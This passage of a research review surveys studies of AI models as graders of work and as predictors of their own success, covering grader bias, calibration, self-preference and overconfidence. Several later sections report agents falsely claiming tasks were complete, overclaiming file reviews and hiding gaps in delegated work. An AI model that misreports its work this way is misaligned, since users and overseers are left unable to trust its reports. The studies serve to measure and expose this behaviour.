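The success rate was about 70% for five-minute tasks, 63% for one-hour tasks and 57% for eight-hour tasks. The leading models improved at every task length. On 90-minute tasks, their success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8%.

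METR's software and research tasks show a much steeper decline, with a coefficient of −1.08 instead of −0.27. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the whole difference only if the typical estimate were off by a factor of 5.5. Errors in the quality ratings would also flatten the curve. If workers accept a share $a$ of the unusable answers and reject a share $b$ of the usable ones, the acceptance rate is

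$$a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ were both 0.2, acceptance would fall with task length only 60% as fast as true success. To explain the whole difference, $a$ and $b$ would have to total about 0.75, which would make the ratings almost worthless. The different kinds of task probably explain more of the difference.

### Thirty-three graders and the same answers

Lyu and Thompson used an extract of 45,796 ratings and held out 4,501 of them, from 901 workers, for testing. Their 33 graders are different setups of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts ask the model to respond as a worker in the occupation, and they describe the answer it is grading as a colleague's. Some setups score one answer at a time, and others score all the answers to an assignment together.

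All 33 graders ordered answers better than chance, which would give a pair accuracy of 0.5. Of these, 25 scored at least 0.60, and the best scored 0.658.

A much simpler program did almost as well. It scores an answer by which words appear in it and how often, giving more weight to words that are rare in other answers. After training on 36,649 worker ratings, it reached 0.643 without using the assignment or the occupation. Most of the graders had no such training, so the comparison somewhat favours the program. The training and test answers came from the same AI models, so the program may partly have learned to recognise the vocabulary of the stronger models. But its result shows that a grader can reach this accuracy without checking whether an answer is correct.

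The graders differed far more in how high they scored. The table shows three that rated one answer at a time.

| | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency program | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

Opus scored 86% of the answers lower than the worker did. On average, 29 of the 33 graders scored lower than the workers, and the median bias was −1.18 points. Llama gave nearly every answer an 8, so its scores differed in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers scored differently. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest bias, but its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than the workers' because its scores bunched near the cut-off.

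These differences also affect conclusions about occupations. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7% of the 307 occupations in the test. Opus did so in 0.3%, which would suggest that AI can do almost no occupation's text work unaided. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations, only slightly less than the 31.3% that would result from calling every occupation acceptable.

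Choosing a grader by how well it orders work, as developers commonly do, can still leave a gap between its acceptance share and the workers'. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the test tasks in half, picked a grader on one half and measured it on the other. The grader with the best pair accuracy missed the workers' acceptance share by 10.5 percentage points on average. Picking the grader with the acceptance share closest to the workers' cut the error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Picking the one with the smallest mean bias always selected GPT-OSS-120B and gave an error of 17.3 points.

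Workers' quality ratings seem especially hard for models to predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini also filled in the rest of the survey. Their answers had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.73 with the workers' on how long a task takes, how often it comes up and how costly a failure would be, but no higher than 0.17 on any rating of an answer's quality. Part of this gap may arise because tasks differ enormously in length, while most answers received fairly high quality scores, which left less variation to predict.

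### What prompting and training repaired

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples in the prompt. Here, each example was another assignment from the same occupation, with its answers and a worker's scores for them. The researchers also tried averaging repeated runs, combining three graders, and fine-tuning (training the model further on the workers' ratings). Most setups used Qwen3.5-9B.

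| Setup | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Acceptance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 0.558 | −1.09 | 47.6% |
| Same, with examples | 0.594 | −2.01 | 31.5% |
| Examples, answers scored together | 0.634 | −1.58 | 36.0% |
| Same, average of five runs | 0.639 | −1.54 | 30.7% |
| Three graders combined (median of four versions) | 0.643 | −1.31 | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
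| Fine-tuned, examples, answers scored together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |

Examples improved the ordering but made Qwen almost a full point harsher, even though workers had scored the examples. Averaging and combining graders barely changed the harshness, since most of the graders are harsh too.

Fine-tuning made the model score answers too high when it scored them one at a time. It gave 89.8% of the answers an 8 or a 9 and never gave a 7. In the training data, 9 was the most common score, although only 27% of answers received it. A model that always outputs its most probable score will therefore give high scores too often, even if it has learned the proportions correctly. Lyu and Thompson consider this explanation compatible with their data but did not test it separately.

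Scoring the answers together brought the fine-tuned model's acceptance share closer to the workers', but its scores' correlation with the workers' averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087 across occupations and from 0.215 to 0.096 across tasks. The same pattern appeared on a second set of tasks and workers, for which the researchers had fixed the criteria in advance. This is probably because a model mostly ranks answers when it sees five side by side. The best of five poor case summaries may then get the same score as the best of five excellent ones. Of the models Lyu and Thompson compared, only the fine-tuned one showed a clear drop in correlation, so scoring answers together does not generally have this effect.

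### What calibration repaired

Calibration uses a sample of worker ratings to correct a model grader's scores. The simplest version adds a constant, as in the example of the five case summaries. A more flexible version replaces each score with the average rating workers gave to answers with that score. Lyu and Thompson tested both versions on tasks they had not used to fit the corrections. Both almost eliminated the mean bias, but the acceptance share was often still wrong.

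| Correction | Median error in acceptance share | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 points | 58.1 points |
| Add a constant | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Translate into the workers' average score | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Translate into the workers' acceptance rate | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ignore the grader and use the sample's acceptance share | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Suppose workers give an average rating of 6.9 to the answers that a grader scores 4, and 7.1 to those it scores 5. Workers may well accept about 60% of both groups. But if each grader score is replaced with the workers' average rating, the whole first group falls below the cut-off of 7 and counts as rejected, while the whole second group counts as accepted. Replacing each score with the workers' acceptance rate avoids this, because both groups then count as about 60% accepted.

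The last row of the table shows that this success proves little about the grader. Anyone with enough worker ratings to calibrate it already has a good estimate of the overall acceptance share. The grader would be useful if it could predict which individual answers workers will accept, but the best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Their typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for giving every answer the average score.

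The same figure limits how many worker ratings a grader can save. One can have a model score everything, have workers rate a sample, and use their ratings to correct the model's average. If the model's scores explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in worker ratings, an ideal correction reduces the uncertainty of the estimate to $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ of what it would be with the worker ratings alone. With $R^2$ at 0.085, uncertainty falls by 4.3%, the same reduction as from collecting about 9% more ratings. In the researchers' simulations, the gain was at most about this large, and some versions of the correction made the estimates slightly worse.

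### Limits of the workers' ratings

Only one worker rated each answer, so we can't measure how closely two workers would agree or how much of the variance a perfect grader could explain. If nine tenths of the variance in individual ratings were noise, the best graders would already explain almost as much as a perfect grader could.

The same worker rated all five answers to an assignment, so a low average may reflect poor answers or a strict worker. This doesn't affect the pairs used to measure ordering, because both scores in a pair come from one person. It is a serious problem for occupation averages, because the test has only about three workers per occupation.

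Lyu and Thompson checked these averages by randomly splitting each occupation's workers into two groups. The two groups' averages had a median correlation of 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages. Even a grader that knew the true quality in each occupation would have an expected correlation of only about 0.30 with the workers' averages. The fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.254 is respectable by comparison, although the reliability estimate is uncertain. Averages for job families, which are much larger groups, have a higher reliability of 0.731.

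The workers reported their own experience, and some may have exaggerated it to qualify for the survey. Mertens and colleagues verified the work history of some participants in a subset of occupations and found no meaningful difference between these participants' responses and those of the others.

### GDPval's experts and automated grader

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses raters with much stronger credentials. They are professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, recruited after a video interview and a background check. They turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and many include spreadsheets, slides or other files.

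Other experts from the same occupation then compared unlabelled pieces of work, usually one by a model and one by a professional. A comparison took over an hour. The main result measures how often experts prefer the model's work, so it does not depend on how strictly anyone uses a nine-point scale. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

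OpenAI also trained an experimental model grader for 220 of the tasks. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader did almost as well as an expert by this measure, but the experts make mistakes themselves.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each comparison has one right answer, and each expert finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

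$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $q = 0.82$, so a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time. A grader that agrees 66% of the time would be right in about 75% of comparisons. These figures are rough because real comparisons can end in ties and experts may make the same mistakes. They suggest that the automated grader is useful but has more room to improve than the five-point gap implies. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not regard the grader as a full substitute.

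GDPval's comparisons also don't show whether work is good enough to use, which acceptance shares try to measure. Work can lose to a professional's and still be usable, so the researchers asked more experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged it unfit for use, including 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% they preferred GPT-5's work after all, and in the rest, nearly half, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

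### Do models favour their own work?

The graders in Lyu and Thompson's audit mostly scored answers by other models. GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven graders that also appears in the survey's March 2026 list of answering models, and Opus 4.7 is newer than every model on that list. Opus's harsh scores therefore apply to other models' work, and the audit does not test whether models favour their own. That question matters when a company has one model both do and approve the work, or has a coding agent review its own patch.

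Measuring such a preference requires human ratings, since a model may score its own answers higher because they are better. With bars for averages, one can calculate

$$\text{preference} = (\bar{x}_{\text{own}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}) - (\bar{y}_{\text{own}} - \bar{y}_{\text{other}})$$

where $x$ is the model's score and $y$ the human's for the same work. A harsh grader can still favour itself. If it scores other models' answers three points below the workers and its own only two points below, its preference is one point.

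Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models used as graders tend to favour text written in their own style. More recent evidence from work tasks is much less direct. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a note on GDPval's results, reports that the automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agrees less with experts when it assesses OpenAI's more capable models. The note calls this self-bias, but it also says that experts agree with each other less about capable models, because those models' work is harder to distinguish from a professional's. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader prefers OpenAI's models, since its extra errors may not favour them.

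del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, took the idea of self-assessment further. A model wrote a practical exam for a work task, created the materials and answer key, and wrote a program to grade the submissions. Of 2,058 core O\*NET tasks in business, computing and management, the researchers kept 149 that a model could do with text alone. They tried to create an exam for each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and 13 models took the exams.

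An exam counted as valid only if its answer key scored at least 99% in its own grading program and the exam passed several checks by the model that wrote it. The scoring check catches grading programs that don't match their answer keys, but it misses wrong answers that appear in both. Claude produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini for 78% and o3 for only 16%. No human workers took the exams, and no experts systematically checked them.

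For 13 tasks, all three models produced a valid exam. The table shows their average scores on these tasks, out of 100.

| Exam written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 67.7 |

All three models scored highest on Gemini's exams, so comparing a model's scores across exams is a poor test of self-preference. Claude scored 1.6 points higher on its own exams than expected from their difficulty and its overall performance, Gemini 2.6 points higher and o3 7.4. With only 13 tasks, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Because a program graded the exams, any advantage probably came from understanding the instructions as their author intended rather than from a preference for a familiar style.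 del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler also conclude that some advantage exists but is not the main reason for the differences in performance.

The choice of exam writer had a much larger effect on the scores, with the average for the same 13 tasks ranging from 30 to 68. As with the graders of finished work, the models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Gemini came last on all three sets of exams, and o3 and Claude were fairly close on two of them. Because scores depend so much on who writes the exam, an AI score of 70% on a task means little unless we know what a competent worker would score on the same exam.

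A model's preference for its own work does no harm when it wrote all the candidates it is judging. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 wrote four versions of a piece of work and another run of GPT-5 picked the best.

### Are the models too harsh or the workers too lenient?

Most model graders give lower scores than the workers do, by more than noise can explain, so either the models are too harsh, the workers are too lenient, or both.

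There is good reason to doubt the ratings from workers, who judged assignments on a survey platform and never had to use the work or answer for its mistakes. A fluent case summary that misstates a ruling may look fine to someone who doesn't check it against the file. The researchers removed inattentive participants, but someone can pass an attention check without verifying every fact. If a model detects errors that workers miss, its lower scores are more accurate.

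But the graders disagree about how much lower the scores should be. The share of work they accept ranges from 3.0% to 97.9%, and Qwen's average fell by nearly a point when the prompt included examples. If the main problem were lenient workers, competent graders should converge on a stricter standard. At most a few of the graders' standards can be right, and a small bias or good ordering doesn't show which.

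The graders may also have read the scale more literally. A strict reader could decide that almost anything with a clumsy sentence fails "requires no edits" and give it a 6. This could explain a difference of one point, but not Opus's average of about 3.7, which lies between "substantial rework" and "major edits". Even with the cut-off lowered to 5, which allows moderate edits, Opus disagreed with the workers' majority in 69.4% of occupations.

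GDPval gives some support to the workers' ratings. Its experts were more experienced than the workers and spent an average of 109 minutes on first-time reviews. They still rated roughly seven in ten of the GPT-5 pieces that lost to a professional's work as either usable or better than that work. This does not confirm the workers' 61.1%, because the tasks were different and GPT-5 was stronger than most of the models in the survey. But it suggests that a standard that accepts only 3% of AI work is too harsh for ordinary professional use. The typical grader rates work about one point lower than the workers do, and the evidence does not show which is more accurate.

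An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having several workers and models rate the same answers, some with planted errors of known seriousness. Lenient workers would accept answers with serious errors, and harsh models would reject answers in which experts could find nothing to correct.

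## Models predicting their own success

Most studies of self-prediction use programming tasks because researchers can check without an expert whether a model correctly predicted that its program would work, by running automated tests. When a model grades a case summary, researchers can only check its score against another reader's opinion.

### Before a single coding task

In a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-5.1) and Anthropic's Claude (up to Sonnet 4.5) families predicted whether they would solve each of BigCodeBench's 1,140 Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Some of the models can reason at length before answering, and the researchers switched this off so that they couldn't solve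 a task in hidden reasoning before making their prediction.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, the gap shrank steadily as general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. The gap can shrink even if a model gets no better at judging its own ability. For example, if a model always predicts 90%, its gap falls from 50 points to 20 when its success rate rises from 40% to 70%.

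Discrimination, the ability to tell future successes from future failures, is not affected in this way. Most models did better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. Most Claude models scored lower than several Llama and GPT models, but only the Claude family's scores appeared to improve with capability. Claude's shrinking gap may therefore reflect some gain in self-knowledge as well as better programming ability.

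### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Its earlier contracts remained in its context, including the code it had submitted and whether that code had passed.

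The researchers built 512 such sequences from 271 tasks that all the models then under test could solve and 193 that none could. Half of the contracts were therefore worth accepting. If a model accepts a share $t$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract.

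Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective as it experienced failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those offered, which is the ideal share, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become stricter without getting better at recognising which tasks it could do. A model that ranks tasks exactly as before can still raise its profit from zero to 20 cents per contract by going from accepting everything to accepting 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones.

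GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions after failing, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models improved their profits considerably, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. For several smaller models, discrimination got worse with experience. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and average predictions were still above 50% on the ninth contract. Besides their experience, the models had a statement in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been "overconfident and should be more judicious".

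Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their predictions. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all decisions fit these cut-offs. The test is a little easy to pass, because the researchers chose each cut-off after seeing the decisions, and if a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a cut-off of zero will match 95% of its decisions. Still, the stated probabilities were clearly closely related to the models' decisions.

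The cut-offs also indicate how the models treated risk. At its cut-off $p_T$, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If $w$ is its profit so far and $u(w)$ is the value it places on that profit, then

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no earnings so far accepts a task only when it estimates its chance of success to be at least 80%. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -4$, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. A model that maximized average profit would have a cut-off of 50%. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

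The same behaviour could also come from a model that treats its own "80%" as an even chance, because such predictions have failed half the time, and so refuses anything below 80%. The decisions alone don't show whether a model is being cautious or discounting inflated estimates. Either way, the models acted fairly consistently on estimates that were too high, and earned less as a result. *MarketBench* (2026) simulated auctions for 93 tasks and reports a realized profit of about $0.006 per task for GPT-5.2, compared with $0.385 for a version with full information.

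### Estimates repeated during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a software project. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI setups (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five Claude setups, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning.

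The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the models, became substantially less overconfident, while all the Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail improved in the early steps, because their confidence rose quickly on the former and slowly on the latter. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence on the tasks they would fail largely caught up.

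OpenAI's models did better in this respect, and all except GPT-5.1 with reasoning became better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Overall, the reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting success or updating their predictions.

### Before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. Fresh copies of the same models estimated the chance of success.

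A copy of the model that judged in advance could read the project's code but not run or change it. A copy that judged afterwards saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes) but had no memory of writing it. Under another version of the prompt, the reviewing copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
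| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches a 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, whereas only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%. Asking a second or third model would have helped little. Before work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

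Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates at three points during the work.

| Share of the steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence rose on SWE-bench Verified. For Opus 4.5, it fell on 97% of the tasks and ended up below the actual success rate. Opus's confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points on average) than on those that failed (38 points), which suggests that the drop was not a response to signs of failure. AUROC stayed at about 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 for Opus, and rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini.

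When the patch was complete, Opus's average prediction went from 17% back up to 61%. The prompt used during the work asked about "signs of confusion", while the later one presented a finished solution for review. How highly a model rates itself seems to depend heavily on what it is shown and told to look for.

### Why judging beforehand may work better

For all three models, predictions made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewer had more information. The AUROC was higher by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty is much larger than these differences. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen a quarter of the time if each direction were random.

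Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing model bases its estimate on how plausible the patch looks and no longer accounts for how hard the task was. For example, before starting a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the setting's correct internal name would be hard to find without outside documentation. A copy of the model reviewing the patch gave it 82% because the code seemed logical, but the patch failed.

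On SWE-bench Verified, however, four of the ten setups (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 without reasoning, and o1) distinguished success from failure significantly better after the work than at the first step. Those agents had done the work themselves and could run commands to test it, while the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read. This could explain the difference, since failed tests can expose problems in a patch that looks plausible, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

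A model can reach an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 by recognising hard tasks, without being able to tell whether a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures these abilities separately by having small Qwen models try the same simulated household tasks several times. One agent's confidence in the first few steps had an AUROC of 0.83 when the comparison was between tasks, but 0.53 when it was between successful and failed attempts at the same task.

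The attempts barely differ at that point, so a low value is unsurprising. But across all steps, the agent reached only 0.65, while a program that used only the number of steps taken reached 0.75. Long attempts tend to fail, so an agent whose confidence drops as the steps add up can appear to be monitoring its work when it is only reacting to the length of the attempt.

### What looking for bugs changes

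Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates and brought them closer to the actual success rates. Kaddour and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins $b$ by stated probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of successes there, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{o}_b\right|$$

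The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus. The predictions were still 20 to 40 points too high. The search also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Lower estimates improve calibration when most tasks fail, so better calibration doesn't show that the reviewers lowered the right ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for one outcome and 11 for the other, about the same as subtracting a constant. Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted to known outcomes, reduced the calibration error of its ordinary reviews to 0.01, but forecasting 35% for every task would do just as well.

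*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) contains an extreme case of this. The study corrected the confidence scores that Google's Gemini gave when judging whether a robot had just made progress. The corrected scores all fell into a single bin that matched Gemini's average accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03%. In another example from the study, a robot that was supposed to mop up a stain dropped the mop, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

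Searching for bugs seems to have helped Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 somewhat in telling failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Opus's fell by 16 and 8, but the gap between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model. In one case, a one-line fix for a library catalogue's search function failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results.

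Models' favouritism towards their own work explains little of their overconfidence. In a test with 25 patches from each source, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Some of that difference may be justified, since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the 100 tasks. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. The estimates were too high for every combination of rater and author.

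### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models are not always overconfident. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six of them read recent papers on language processing and propose small experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then ran the experiments, 415 in all. These forecasts are about both the world and the model's own judgment in designing a test, so they are self-reports in a looser sense than a model's predictions about its own code.

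The third column of numbers below gives the Brier score a forecaster would get by always predicting the share of a model's results that pass. If that share is $q$, the score is $q(1-q)$. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Results that passed | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | too high |
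| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | too low |

Five of the six models did better than the constant forecast, even though that forecast is based on the actual pass rate, which the models didn't have. GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models, did worse. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest Brier score, partly because its results seldom passed, which makes it easier to score well by predicting failure. But its score was also 25% lower than the constant forecast's, the largest relative improvement. Designing an experiment gave a model little advantage in forecasting it. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registered proposals was about as accurate. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, with a 95% interval for the difference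 that includes zero.

Even after doing the work, models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six companies on answering questions. When the relevant evidence was buried, the agents stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers, and below 50 for only 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale, though not always accurately. When the evidence was not buried, it gave 20 answers an average confidence of 86, and 65% of them were right.

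Many agents simply report that the work is done, without stating a probability. *CURA* (2026) counted such reports on 361 computer-use tasks for a strong agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model.

| | Qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 290 | 113 |
| Reports of success | 331 | 214 |
| False reports of success | 64 | 118 |
| Share of success reports that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
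| Reports of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's success reports are more likely to be true, but only because it succeeds more often. It failed 71 tasks and reported success on 64 of them, or 90%. The weaker agent failed 248 tasks and reported success on 118 of them, or 48%. The weaker agent's reports were therefore more useful for finding failures.

Other studies of such reports find the same problem, but its extent varies widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on a set of tasks with everyday apps, counting only agents that explicitly signal completion. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% to 89% within each benchmark. It was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after exploring only briefly.

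*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave six models a set of files to review. The researchers counted a file as reviewed if even one line of it had appeared, but in 67.9% of runs the agent still did not open every file. When agents delegated parts of the review and left it incomplete, they did not disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

How often agents falsely report finishing a task also depends on the situation. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested nine deployed agents on scripted tasks. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Some of these agents may have meant that their own part was finished, but a user who reads "complete" would not know that.

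### How people compare

People are often overconfident too, so a model's errors are more informative when people have made predictions about the same things. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025, *Memory & Cognition*) compared people with chatbots in five studies. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini) and, in the last two studies, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Topics included American football results, a drawing game and factual questions.

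In the football study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard predicted the winners of each week's games and then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. The last column shows the average gap between the estimated and actual share of correct predictions, counting overestimates and underestimates alike.

| | Correct predictions | Own estimate | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
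| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's error was significantly smaller than people's and about as small as it could be. With 12 to 16 games a week, luck alone moves the share of correct predictions by about 10 points in a typical week, so even a forecaster who knew its long-run accuracy exactly would miss by that much. Bard was marginally overconfident, and people were slightly underconfident.

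Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that people and chatbots both tended to overestimate how well they would do, but only people appeared able to adjust their estimates afterwards. Someone who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate 16 when asked later.

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues limits how far this generalises. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more cautious after failures, but they had been told which attempts failed. The people in the example lowered their estimates because of what they noticed while answering. Models may be able to use a stated result but miss signs of difficulty that a person would notice. The chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested are also several generations old, and nobody has repeated the comparison using models from late 2026.

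People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that the confidence of Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's is. When the prompt asked a model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, its stated confidence changed in ways that reflected stereotypes, while its accuracy stayed the same.

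Kanke's results resemble the human pattern. The models whose work seldom passed overestimated their success, and the two whose work passed about half the time underestimated it. This needs no special psychological explanation, because compressed forecasts, like Claude's estimates of task length, are too high at the low end and too low at the high end.

### Work other than programming

Limited evidence from fields other than programming mostly suggests that models do not predict their own competence well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their own skill from a description of a prediction task, and these ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance. Performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset, so a model's general knowledge of a subject is weak evidence of how well it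 will do on any one task in that subject.

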